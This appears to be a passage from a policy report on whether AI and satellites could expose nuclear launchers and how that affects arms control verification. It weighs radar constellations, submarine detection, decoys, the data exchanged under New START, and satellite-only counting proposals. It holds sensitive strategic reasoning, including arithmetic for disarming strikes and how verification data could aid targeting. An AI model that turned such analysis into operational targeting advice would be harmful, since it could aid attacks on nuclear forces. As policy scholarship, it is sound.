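The minimum delay depends mainly on how many radar satellites are in orbit. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of a US system for tracking missile launchers. The most capable version had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, plus about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20–40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing around $1 billion.

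MacDonald (2021), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated attacks on trucks and reached similar figures. Tracking them would take 50 or more radar satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that cheap countermeasures could defeat such a system and that countries already have some of them, so he thought it unlikely to upset strategic stability.

The cost estimate may not last. Fetter and Sankaran report that the Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million each, with a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres. At that price, 300 of them would cost at most $3 billion. This comparison overstates the advantage of small satellites, because wide and constant coverage takes more power or a larger antenna than a sharp image of one spot. Still, the countermeasures probably now support MacDonald's conclusion better than the price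 does.

The US Space Force is working on satellites that track vehicles on the ground. Albon (2025), in *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission*, reported a plan to launch the first of them within a year. According to Defense Daily, they would first serve Indo-Pacific Command, whose region includes China. In July 2026, the nominee to lead the Space Force named satellites that track moving targets as a top priority, along with the ability to disrupt China's military satellites (Wolfe, 2026, *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*). The service has since set up its first operational unit for this work, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*.

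Most of the money the government has disclosed is for tracking aircraft. A 2025 budget law provided up to $2.2 billion for that and $100 million for tracking vehicles on the ground. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* announced a further $4.16 billion for SpaceX, also for tracking aircraft. The total for ground tracking could be much larger, because one of the partners, the National Reconnaissance Office, runs US spy satellites and keeps its budget secret.

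Large constellations have also been slow to arrive. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined a planned network of at least 300–500 satellites in low orbit. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, expects to spend nearly $35 billion on it through fiscal year 2029. These satellites use infrared sensors to follow missiles in flight, so they would not find a parked truck. But the agency is trying to quickly build hundreds of military satellites and connect them to each other and to the ground, which a truck-hunting network would also require.

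GAO found that the agency had overstated how ready its technology was. Contractors had to rework commercial parts that were supposed to be proven. In June 2024 their schedules showed that they would miss launches planned for April and June 2025, yet a month later the agency told GAO that the launches were on schedule. The agency later moved the first launch to autumn 2025 and then to May 2026. Each satellite lasts only about five years, so the United States would have to keep buying replacements. A Pentagon estimate from 2023 put the cost at $112.5 billion or more through 2040.

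The network has made some progress since then. In July 2026 Space Systems Command launched another batch of its relay satellites, which pass data to one another and to the ground. *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (Jewett, 2026) reported that tests of these satellites were going much faster than earlier tests. Costs are still a problem for this network and for other programmes. SatNews' *GAO Report Cites $11 Billion Cost Overruns and Launch Delivery Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a 32 percent cost rise across the Space Force's main satellite and ground programmes.

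The United States is paying to track vehicles from space, but none of this is public evidence that it has the near-constant coverage needed to hunt every launcher.

### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies search for submarines mostly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it. Designers have made submarines very quiet, and commercial shipping makes the ocean louder. Winter-Levy said nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

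Submarines haven't always been so safe. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. He adds that the advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

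AI might help by combining faint signals from many sensors, such as sonar recordings, the slight disturbance that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and radar images of the wake that a submarine can leave on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites that shine lasers into the sea, which he says could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. That figure seems optimistic for most waters, because blue-green light penetrates seawater better than most radiation but still fades quickly where the water is cloudy.

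A single detection is also of little use, because a submarine moving at just 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometres a day later. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, but expects underwater drones to follow them after that. Winter-Levy doubts this because covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of them can't stay out for long or communicate far without being noticed, and a rival could sabotage any that came near its coast.

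Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated New START, is less confident than Winter-Levy that submarines will stay hidden. She argues in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that satellites and AI are already making Russian and Chinese missile trucks harder to conceal. She had long doubted that the same could happen to submarines, but progress in quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make very sensitive measurements, led her to wonder whether it might in 20 or 25 years. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. The two forecasts are fairly close, and neither implies that submarines are about to lose their concealment.

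All of this applies to submarines at sea. Submarines in port are easy to find, and so are missile trucks in their garages. Fetter and Sankaran worry that satellites could detect a country preparing to send these forces out, and that a rival that expected war would then be tempted to strike before they left.

### How many would survive

Any launchers that survive an attack can be used to retaliate, so a disarming strike has to destroy all of them. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and a rival can find and destroy each one with probability 0.95. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. If the rival improves to 0.99, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none does rises to 37 percent. At 0.999 it is 90 percent. Whether a disarming strike could work therefore depends almost entirely on the last few percentage points of performance.

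Submarines make the attacker's task harder. If the same country also had ten submarines at sea and the rival could sink each with probability 0.95, the chance of sinking them all would be 60 percent. If the rival could also destroy each truck with probability 0.99, its chance of destroying every truck and submarine would be about 22 percent. Missing one submarine could be a catastrophe, because each may carry as many as 200 warheads.

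This arithmetic assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. That is unrealistic, because the same software would sort the images of every launcher, and a camouflage net that hid one would probably hide others. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker's system works as intended and destroys each launcher with probability 0.995, and a 10 percent chance that the defender has a trick that fools it, which lowers the probability to 0.545. The average probability is still 0.95, so five launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 percent to about 55 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that around 45 survive.

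Correlated failures should therefore worry both sides. The 0.6 percent figure shouldn't reassure the defender much, because a system that works at all may work everywhere. The attacker has to guess whether the defender has a trick it doesn't know about, and can't find out by practising. Lalwani imagined an adviser telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asked whether the president would believe it. A president who thought the system had a nine-in-ten chance of being right would still be accepting a one-in-ten risk of retaliation from dozens of missiles.

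### What the hiders can do

Decoys are probably the best way to protect truck-mounted launchers. If a country mixes 900 convincing decoys with 100 launchers, an attacker who can't tell them apart has to hit 1,000 targets. If the attacker's sightings are 15 minutes old, that would take more than 6,000 warheads. Submarines can use decoys too, such as underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine.

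A defender can also jam the sensors. Jamming may reveal the launcher's general area, since the attacker will notice where its radar has stopped working, but an hour's gap in coverage is enough for the attacker to lose track of the launcher again.

In a war, the defender could attack the satellites. General Stephen Whiting of U.S. Space Command told the Senate that Russia is pursuing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites in orbit. Such a weapon could presumably disable many at once. Attacking them one at a time is less promising because, as Fetter and Sankaran note, large constellations can lose satellites without failing, and a single rocket can already carry dozens of small replacements. Attacking satellites would also be provocative, so it does nothing to keep launchers hidden in peacetime.

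AI can help hide nuclear forces as well as find them. Lalwani cites Edward Geist's argument that militaries could use AI to plan better deception. Because rivals train their software on parade footage, a country might also parade launchers that look different from the ones it sends into the field, though its rivals would adapt in turn.

A country can take many of these measures without AI as good as its rival's, which is partly why Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive.

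### Whether AI could outrun them

Pimpale responds that AI could change the costs. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of defeating it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, missile defence is too expensive to sustain. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the rival can't afford to keep up. The same could happen with radar satellites and drones if AI cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, as he thinks it could.

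Pimpale's own figures support a smaller cut. For two rocket companies, he reports that research and development takes 28–48 percent of spending and administration another 21–22 percent. The remaining 31–51 percent goes to manufacturing and launches. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would have to make parts and manufacturing much cheaper too. Pimpale argues that it could, because much of a component's price also pays for engineering. A device that helps determine which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. His argument is plausible for electronics, but less so for fuel, metal and test sites.

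He also compares expensive satellites mainly with expensive silos, submarines and launchers. He lists the defender's options as building more weapons, closing or sabotaging the rival's lead in AI, and negotiating. He doesn't discuss decoys or netting, the measures Winter-Levy and Lalwani rely on most. Cheaper satellites would not help much if the defender could defeat each new one with something that costs even less.

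The stronger argument for concern is about the periods Winter-Levy and Lalwani fear most, when better software gives one country an advantage before its rival notices. But software can't find a launcher that no sensor has detected, so a sudden improvement in software is most dangerous where sensors already collect more data than analysts can process. That may be the case for truck-mounted launchers, but it is much less likely for submarines in the open ocean, where the sensors are missing.

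Militaries are also slow to trust new tools. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucracy to delay the use of any breakthrough, especially when a mistake could mean nuclear retaliation. But he and Lalwani say that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion, and that governments should prepare for it even if they think it unlikely.

### Why the fear matters for limits

A country can respond to better detection by building more launchers, but the number it needs rises steeply. Suppose a government wants five launchers to survive on average. If it thinks a rival can destroy each one with probability 0.9, it needs 50 launchers. At 0.95 it needs 100, and at 0.99 it needs 500. Under New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, a country that wanted 500 missile trucks would have had little room for other missiles and bombers. It could instead have put more warheads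 on each launcher so that the survivors could do more damage, but it would then have been limited by the treaty's ceiling on warheads.

This calculation uses the government's own estimate of the probability. The government can't inspect its rival's software, and if it guesses too low it could lose its deterrent, so it has good reason to guess high. A mistaken fear can therefore produce the same demand for weapons as a justified one, even if the sensors don't exist. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, worked through how China might protect its DF-31 missile trucks from a proposed American radar network that was never built.

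A state whose missiles become easier to find does not always need more weapons. It could use decoys, netting and faster trucks, which would not have counted toward New START's ceilings. Gottemoeller also points out that if concealment failed completely, extra missiles would add little, because a rival could target each one as soon as its owner deployed it. The pressure to build more weapons is greatest when detection is good but imperfect, which is also the most likely situation for trucks over the next decade or so.

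A treaty ceiling can protect hidden forces because it limits the attacker's warheads too. Li doubted that the radar network could track the DF-31 persistently, but still thought the missile's survival was not guaranteed, because the US arsenal was so large. Under the assumptions in the table above, an attacker with 1,550 warheads could use 15 or 16 against each of 100 launchers, enough to cover the area a truck can reach in about 24 minutes. If the attack takes longer than that, some launchers are likely to escape even if the attacker uses every warhead. Faster missiles or better predictions would remove this protection. The treaty would then stop the threatened country from adding launchers while leaving its rival with enough warheads to destroy the existing ones.

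## Does information given for verification help an attacker?

A treaty requires a government to disclose more about its hidden missiles, which it is reluctant to do if it fears they could be attacked. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency–security trade-off is the main reason countries so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals don't avoid an expensive arms race by agreeing on its likely outcome and keeping the money, which would leave both better off. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. But a country could remove that fear by letting its rival's inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman show that if this openness created no military disadvantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle must therefore be the military disadvantage that openness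 creates. For example, inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also see how its owner guards it.

### When no level of openness works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country could secretly arm while another monitors it. For a deal to hold, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating isn't worth the risk (the transparency requirement). But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring country would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal (the security requirement).

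Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the transparency requirement is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here τ is the chance that the watcher detects a secret build-up in a given period, and λ is the chance that the build-up succeeds in that period. G is the cheater's gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses if caught. The left side includes λ because a successful build-up also becomes known and ends the deal.

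If λ is 0.1, S is 5, k is 0.5 and G is 20, the watcher needs at least a 22 percent chance of detecting cheating in each period. If G doubles to 40, the watcher needs at least a 67 percent chance.

The security requirement sets a maximum chance of detection. Suppose this is 50 percent, because the access needed for a higher chance would reveal too much about the watched country's defences. With the smaller gain from cheating, any chance between 22 and 50 percent would work, and the rival would need no inspections if its satellites already gave it a 30 percent chance. With the larger gain, the minimum is higher than the maximum, so no inspection plan can satisfy both countries.

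Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several negotiations. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides reached the INF Treaty in 1987 after the United States instead asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

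Iraq is their example of failure. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that handled his personal security. That agency also hid the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to look there. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

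These cases show that governments worry about the trade-off, but it is harder to show that it alone prevented a deal. A government that objects to inspections on security grounds may have other motives. In the INF talks, Soviet leaders eventually decided that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence.

### How technology changes the odds

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman argues that new technology's effect on the range of workable deals depends on unilateral monitoring, demonstrable control and concealment.

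Unilateral monitoring is what a country can observe without the other's help. If better satellites raised the chance of detection from 30 to 70 percent in the example above, both deals would become possible without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think improved satellites made a similar difference in the Cold War, when talks on a freeze failed in 1964 but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded.

Demonstrable control is the ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to prove that limit to the other side. Vaynman gives the example of a human inspector. The host can decide where the inspector goes and for how long, but can't stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is easier to control because both sides can agree on its resolution and where it points. Better control makes it safe to allow more monitoring, which raises the 50 percent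 maximum.

A country that gets better at hiding secrets unrelated to the treaty can safely allow more access, but if it gets better at hiding violations, its rival will demand more access. Vaynman expects most new methods of concealment to have both effects.

AI is useful for unilateral monitoring because intelligence agencies have more images than their analysts can review. Vaynman adds that AI can fail in strange ways on unfamiliar data, so analysts can't rely on its results without checking them.

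A country would struggle to prove that its monitoring software collects only what the treaty allows, because it would have to explain how the software works, which could reveal a lot about its other military software. Even the owner may not fully understand what a neural network has learned. The watched country also can't tell what its rival's software will later infer from the data. An officer preparing a base for inspectors used to have a fair idea of what to cover up, but this is much harder to judge if the rival can combine a small detail with thousands of others.

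Keeping AI out of the inspections doesn't solve this last problem, because analysts can run the inspectors' notes through software at home. Still, Vaynman suspects that cameras and human eyes will remain the main tools of verification because both sides know what these tools can reveal. New START inspectors used tape measures and pocket calculators, which fits this argument well.

AI can also help a country hide things. Researchers have made software misread a street sign by putting stickers on it, and a speaker at a US military research event in 2019 suggested that the same trick could make software mistake a tank for a delivery truck. A government could also release fake satellite images. Images from other satellites would expose most fakes, but checking takes time. Image generators have improved greatly since Vaynman wrote in 2021, so fakes are probably a bigger problem now.

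Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, worry that countries secretly building a first bomb could get better at hiding it faster than others get better at detecting it. They argue that commercial demand drives steady progress in general-purpose AI, while governments tend to improve their detection methods in bursts after a crisis. This argument applies less to Russia and the United States, which already know where most of each other's nuclear bases are.

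Overall, Vaynman judges that small satellites make agreements more likely and AI makes them less likely. But she thinks AI should make agreements easier if they rely only on each side's own sensors. That would include an agreement without inspectors, like the one Morić and Korda propose, as long as it didn't ask governments to reveal much more than satellites can already see.

### What New START's data gave away

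Some kinds of verification data would help an attacker much more than others. The table covers five kinds that the United States and Russia exchanged under New START.

| Information | What it helps to prove | How long it stays useful to an attacker | Can satellites see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo locations | The number of silo launchers | Decades | Yes |
| Mobile-missile bases | How many trucks belong where | Years for the base, minutes for a truck that has left it | The bases, and trucks parked in the open |
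| Movement and status notices | That the shared database is up to date | Days for one notice, years for a pattern | Some of the movements |
| Missile identifiers | That a missile is the one its owner declared | The life of the missile | No |
| Warheads per missile | Compliance with the warhead ceiling | Until the owner changes the load | Not unless the owner uncovers them |

The question is easiest to answer for silo locations, because silos are hard to build in secret. Morić and Korda estimate that digging one US Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and crews usually build silos far from cities, where the work stands out. A rival that can find silos for itself gains very little from a list of them, with or without AI.

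An attacker with a list of mobile-missile bases knows where to start looking. New START didn't require Russia to say when its missile trucks left on patrol, and observers soon lose sight of a truck on the road. But an attacker could use software to count the trucks at a base and subtract that from the declared number to find how many were away.

The declared total may be more sensitive than any launcher's location. An attacker that hopes to destroy every launcher needs to know when it has found them all. If it has located 95 and trusts a declared total of 100, it knows at least five could retaliate, which should discourage an attack. If the declared total is 95, it may think a disarming strike would work. Without a reliable total, it could never be sure it had found every launcher. A treaty that limits launchers can't keep this number secret. Vaynman says nothing can ease the trade-off when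 the same fact both proves compliance and exposes a weakness.

Most movement notices came too late to help with targeting. After a crew took a missile off its launcher, for instance, its government had five days to report the change, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Each side had to give one kind of notice in advance, 48 hours before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, partly so that the other side's satellites could follow it. Attacking one spare missile would achieve little, but watching it travel could show what a missile convoy looks like and which roads it uses.

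AI probably adds most to the risk when this information is used to train software. Software learns to recognize launchers from labelled images, and an inspection report or a notice can provide the label. A radar image of a shelter is much more useful for training if the analyst knows the shelter held a launcher that day. It's hard to say how much this would help, since each country has been photographing the other's launchers for decades. Vaynman points out that software trained on a rival's data is vulnerable if the rival falsifies it, although a false declaration would violate the treaty.

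Software could use a missile's identifier, which doesn't reveal where the missile is, to link years of notices into a history of that missile, including how often it went in for repair. If one type broke down often, the rival might conclude that fewer missiles of that type would work in a war. Vaynman makes a similar point about spare parts.

Knowing how many warheads each missile carries can help an attacker decide what to hit first. Suppose a country has 20 silos holding missiles with ten warheads each and 80 holding missiles with one, for a total of 280 warheads. An attacker has 40 warheads and needs two to destroy each silo. If it knows which missiles carry ten, it can destroy 200 warheads, or 71 percent of the total. If it picks silos at random, it destroys 56 on average.

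New START's six-monthly updates included a warhead total for each base, so anyone who also knew how many missiles were there could work out the average number of warheads per missile without AI. Each side disclosed the figures for individual missiles only at the bases inspectors visited. Because the average was enough to show which bases mattered most, withholding the exact figures protected less than it might seem.

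### Russia's complaint about its bases

When Vladimir Putin suspended New START in February 2023, he accused the United States of seeking Russia's strategic defeat while still trying to "get to our nuclear facilities". Morić and Korda cite this speech as evidence that Russia won't accept regular inspections.

Russia's complaint makes sense under Coe and Vaynman's theory. The United States was arming a country at war with Russia, and inspectors at a bomber base could notice guard routines, air defences and other details that would help in an attack. Russia also had to consider whether the United States would pass what they learned to Ukraine, as Saddam worried about what inspectors might tell his opponents.

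The risk of helping an attacker is a less convincing reason for stopping the data exchanges. The United States had held the coordinates and site diagrams since 2011, and the suspension could not take them back. A late notice about a missile in a repair shop would have been little use to Ukraine. Meeting Putin's conditions for returning to the treaty, which concerned Ukraine and the British and French arsenals, would not have made the data safer to share. This suggests he was using the treaty partly as leverage.

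Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, recognizes that it is hard to prove compliance without helping spies, but thinks other obstacles to talks come first. Russia's behavior in 2023 fits that view fairly well. Security fears probably explain some of its objection to inspectors, but don't fully explain why it ended the whole arrangement.

### The attack on the bombers

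On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked at least four airfields with drones launched from trucks inside Russia, and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025) could not verify that number, but the available evidence showed several Tu-95 bombers damaged, probably beyond repair.

Some commentators blamed New START for leaving Russia's bombers exposed. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia's nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) reported that the treaty required Russia to keep them in the open, where satellites could see them. Michael Flynn, a former US national security adviser, said much the same, according to Asianet Newsable.

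New START allowed Russia to keep its working bombers under cover at any time. Article X of the treaty banned concealment but exempted "environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms". Pavel Podvig, who directs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, told Meduza that these shelters include hangars. A country had to display a bomber in the open only to declare it eliminated. By June 2025, Russia had in any case stopped taking part in the treaty.

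The attack doesn't seem to have depended on treaty data either. Podvig thought it probably needed no special intelligence from the United States. He said "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the aircraft were there.

He described no role for AI and said the drone operators had reportedly chosen the targets themselves. Even if software helped fly or aim some of the drones, recognizing a large bomber on a runway doesn't require a treaty database. The operation is therefore poor evidence that AI can turn verification data into a target list.

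The attack is better evidence that being visible can be dangerous. Morić and Korda propose that satellites read codes painted on bombers parked in the open. Commentators wrongly said that New START left bombers exposed, but that criticism would be closer to the truth for this proposed replacement. Russia might still accept the plan if it had to uncover the aircraft only briefly and at agreed times. But drones hidden near an airfield could wait for that moment, and the attackers might come from a country that never signed the agreement.

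### Can a treaty reveal less?

Supporters of data exchanges can reply that rivals already know much of what a treaty asks for. This is largely true of silos, bases and bombers, which even commercial satellites can photograph, but less so of identifiers and warhead numbers. Even where photographs are available, the owner's confirmation adds information. An analyst may suspect from photographs that a base has nine launchers, but a declaration backed by inspections makes that estimate much more reliable, whether for checking a treaty or for planning an attack.

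Even old data can help an attacker find mobile launchers, because crews' habits last after a single report on one launcher has become useless. Suppose a country has 60 places where it can hide a launcher, and reports that arrive a month late show that crews use ten of them 80 percent of the time. An attacker that can hit only ten places would then have an 80 percent chance of hitting the right one, compared with 17 percent if it guessed. New START avoided this danger by not requiring reports on patrols. If a new treaty required such reports, even long after the patrols, they would contain the kind of pattern that software is good at finding, unless crews chose their hiding places at random for years.

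The most promising approach is to disclose less. The factory sensor used under the INF Treaty did this. Physicists have since worked on ways to check a warhead without learning its design. Morić and Korda suggest marking each missile truck with a symbol for its base instead of a unique number. Satellites could then count the trucks without telling them apart, and crews could remove the symbols before going on patrol.

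Narrow disclosure also makes cheating easier. Under New START, the host could cover a missile's re-entry vehicles so that inspectors counted the bumps without seeing the design. Morić and Korda report that Russian inspectors objected to the hard covers on US Trident missiles because they suspected the covers could hide more than the permitted eight warheads. Russia had an hour to lock down a base after the Americans named it for inspection, which was often long enough to drive mobile launchers out. The delay helped keep the launchers' whereabouts secret, but it sometimes left inspectors with fewer launchers to check.

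New START's confidentiality rules helped keep verification information from other countries and terrorists, but they did nothing to stop the treaty partner from using it.

AI makes the risk of a narrow disclosure harder to judge because a government has to consider how a rival might combine it with other facts. If a launcher could be in any of 80 places, three harmless-looking facts that each rule out half of the remaining places would narrow the search to ten. A government can limit each disclosure, but it doesn't know what else its rival has collected or how well the rival's software can combine the information.

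Vaynman suggests that rivals could build monitoring software together so that both would understand what it can do. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on technical work of this kind even at tense moments in the Cold War. Joint development would help with a camera that has to recognize one type of missile and ignore everything else. But neither side could check what other programs the other later ran on the same images, so the software would have to delete or withhold anything not needed to verify the treaty before the images left the site.

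The safest assumption is that the rival will analyze any data that does leave the site as well as anyone could. Silo locations would still be safe to share, because the rival already knows them. Sharing the current positions of missile trucks on patrol and submarines at sea would be unsafe, but New START never required it.

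## Can launchers be counted from space without inspectors?

Satellites already photograph most silos, bombers and missile bases, so a treaty that relied on them would require each country to reveal less than one with inspectors. In November 2025, Morić and Korda set out how the United States and Russia could check a limit on launchers with satellites.

### The proposal

Their plan starts with four commitments, all familiar from New START:

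1. Keep to the old ceilings on launchers and warheads.
2. Resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of deployed weapons.
3. Resume notifying each other when they build or eliminate one.
4. Refrain from interfering with each other's satellites and other sensors.

None of this needs new technology. The two countries would also set up a joint body, like New START's commission, to discuss technical questions and disputes.

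Each country would then expose its launchers to the other's satellites. The inspecting country would name a silo and a time window, and the owner would open the silo door while a satellite passed over. Submarine crews in port would open the hatches over their launch tubes in the same way. A country that kept submarines in an underground base would have to announce each departure and show the submarine to satellites before it sailed.

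Missile trucks at their bases would carry a code or a base symbol, and crews would bring them into the open at set times or on request. The trucks could hide again on patrol, which limits how much the exposure helps an attacker. Bombers would have codes on their wings or fuselage. Radar satellites would image each air base in all weather, and a program would count the bombers. When the sky cleared, a sharper camera would photograph the codes so that analysts could compare them with a shared database.

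Opening the silos matters because New START's limit of 700 counted only launchers with a missile inside, plus bombers. A country has little reason to pretend that an empty silo is loaded, so the other side would mostly ask to see silos declared empty. Suppose a country declares 100 silos empty but has secretly loaded ten of them. If the other side picks ten of the 100 at random each year, it has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one loaded silo in the first year. If it picks 30, the chance is 98 percent. If only two silos are loaded, the chance falls to 19 percent with ten openings and 51 percent with 30. Morić and Korda think their plan could allow more checks a year than New START did, because remote checks disrupt a base less than a visit by inspectors.

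The calculation assumes that a satellite can tell a loaded silo from an empty one, which is less certain than it sounds.

### The precedent of SALT II

The United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers without inspectors. SALT II, the unratified 1979 treaty that both observed until 1986, capped missile launchers and bombers at 2,400, due to fall later to 2,250, and banned building new land-based ICBM launchers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each side used its own satellites and other sensors to check the other.

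The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verification, considered monitoring adequate if it allowed the United States to "protect the substance of SALT". The country did not expect to catch every violation. In 1979 Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* argued that US sensors could detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating. Morić and Korda defend their own plan in similar terms.

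SALT II was easier to check in one respect, because it counted launchers whether or not they held a missile, so nobody had to look inside. A new agreement could do the same by keeping New START's ceiling of 800 launchers and dropping the ceiling of 700 on deployed ones. Each side could then deploy at most 100 more missiles and bombers than New START allowed. That increase may be acceptable if it means no silos have to be opened, although each extra missile could carry several warheads.

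The end of SALT II is less encouraging. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, President Ronald Reagan complained that the Soviet Union had done nothing to correct its violations and was still building up its forces. One alleged violation was the SS-25, a truck-mounted missile. The treaty allowed only one new type of ICBM, and the United States said the SS-25 was a second, while Moscow called it an upgrade of an older missile. American sensors had detected the SS-25, but sharper photographs would not have settled the dispute over how to classify it.

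The physicist David Hafemeister later criticized the US executive branch for focusing on minor issues and failing to weigh the military importance of Soviet violations against what arms control had achieved. Minor issues could also undermine a satellite-only agreement, because a government that wanted to leave could always find something suspicious in the images.

In 1985 SIPRI's *Verification* judged that cooperative measures without on-site inspection added significantly to compliance checks, which supports the new plan. It also judged that inspections were less useful than many in the West believed, but this deserves less weight because it predates the two sides' extensive experience of inspections under the INF Treaty and START I.

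### What satellites have shown so far

The best evidence is the discovery of China's silo fields in 2021. Korda says his colleague Hans Kristensen used a short clip from Chinese state media to find a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres. China had covered new silos there with inflatable domes, like those used over tennis courts in winter, to protect the silos from desert weather and hide them from satellites. But the domes were so distinctive that other researchers used them to find three more fields, with room for 320 silos, within a month.

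Morić and Korda also present commercial images of a base in Pakistan, where analysts could tell types of missile truck apart by their size and number of axles. Other images show cranes and missile loaders working on silos in Russia and China. The program that sorted aircraft at Dyagilevo also detected which ones had moved between satellite passes.

Seeing inside a launcher is harder. In a commercial image with 30-centimetre resolution, Morić and Korda could make out five bumps in a submarine's open launch tubes but could not tell whether they were missile canisters or watertight seals. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Patton and Podvig found it similarly difficult to tell from existing photographs whether an open silo held a missile.

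Government satellites have better cameras than commercial ones. In 2019 President Donald Trump posted a classified photograph of a failed Iranian missile launch. Analysts outside government used its shadows and viewing angle to identify the American spy satellite that had probably taken it, and concluded that such satellites could resolve details about ten centimetres across. At that resolution a missile two metres wide would span 20 pixels, compared with about seven in a 30-centimetre image. Morić and Korda think this would probably be enough to tell whether a silo held a missile, if the weather was good and the owner cooperated. Commercial satellites are catching up. Korda reported in July 2026 that several companies could take images at 25 centimetres or better.

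The owner could make the check easier by painting the missile's nose a bright color, lighting the silo or placing radar reflectors in empty silos. Aircraft can also be hard to check because the distinguishing details are small. Nuclear-capable B-52s have a fin on each side of the fuselage that the non-nuclear versions lack, but each fin is only about 30 centimeters long, or one pixel in a typical high-resolution commercial image.

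These demonstrations show what satellites can see, but not how often analysts interpret the images correctly. Measuring that would require a test in which the owner follows the proposed procedure and someone could check what the launchers contain. Patton and Podvig suggest such an experiment, using one of the 50 empty US silos or a silo at the Baykonur launch site in Kazakhstan.

### What the software does

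The software would find possible launchers in an image, sort them by type, and flag changes since the last image of the same place. Morić and Korda would use it on radar images first.

Analysts can find changes on the ground by comparing radar echoes from two satellite passes along the same orbit. The echoes match closely where the ground has not changed, but not along the tracks of a heavy truck that crossed soft ground between the passes. Analysts can therefore see where the truck went even if no satellite image captured it. Morić and Korda show tracks detected this way, left by military vehicles near Yelnya in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine. Rain and farm work also disturb the ground, so the software has to be trained to pick out the changes that matter.

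To recognize launchers, the software needs many labelled images of them and of objects that look like them. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) describes a search for air-defence missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. An early version of the software cut the area that people had to examine to about 135 square kilometres. They checked the remaining 2,100 possible sites in an average of 42 minutes, 81 times faster than a search without software. The researchers then trained separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch trucks. They included pictures of empty pads when training the missile detector so that it would not mistake a pad for a missile.

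That search had some advantages, because air-defence sites stay in one place and often have a distinctive layout. Missile trucks move, and there are fewer of them to learn from. Radar images are also harder to interpret than photographs, because an aircraft can look very different on radar from another angle. Software that works at one base may therefore do worse at another. Pulella, Sica and colleagues studied this problem for aircraft in *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (2024). Lang, Fu and colleagues found in a 2025 review, *Recent Advances in Deep-Learning-Based SAR Image Target Detection and Recognition*, that the field still faced severe challenges. One newer approach, used in *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), is to train a general model on radar images before teaching it to recognize particular targets.

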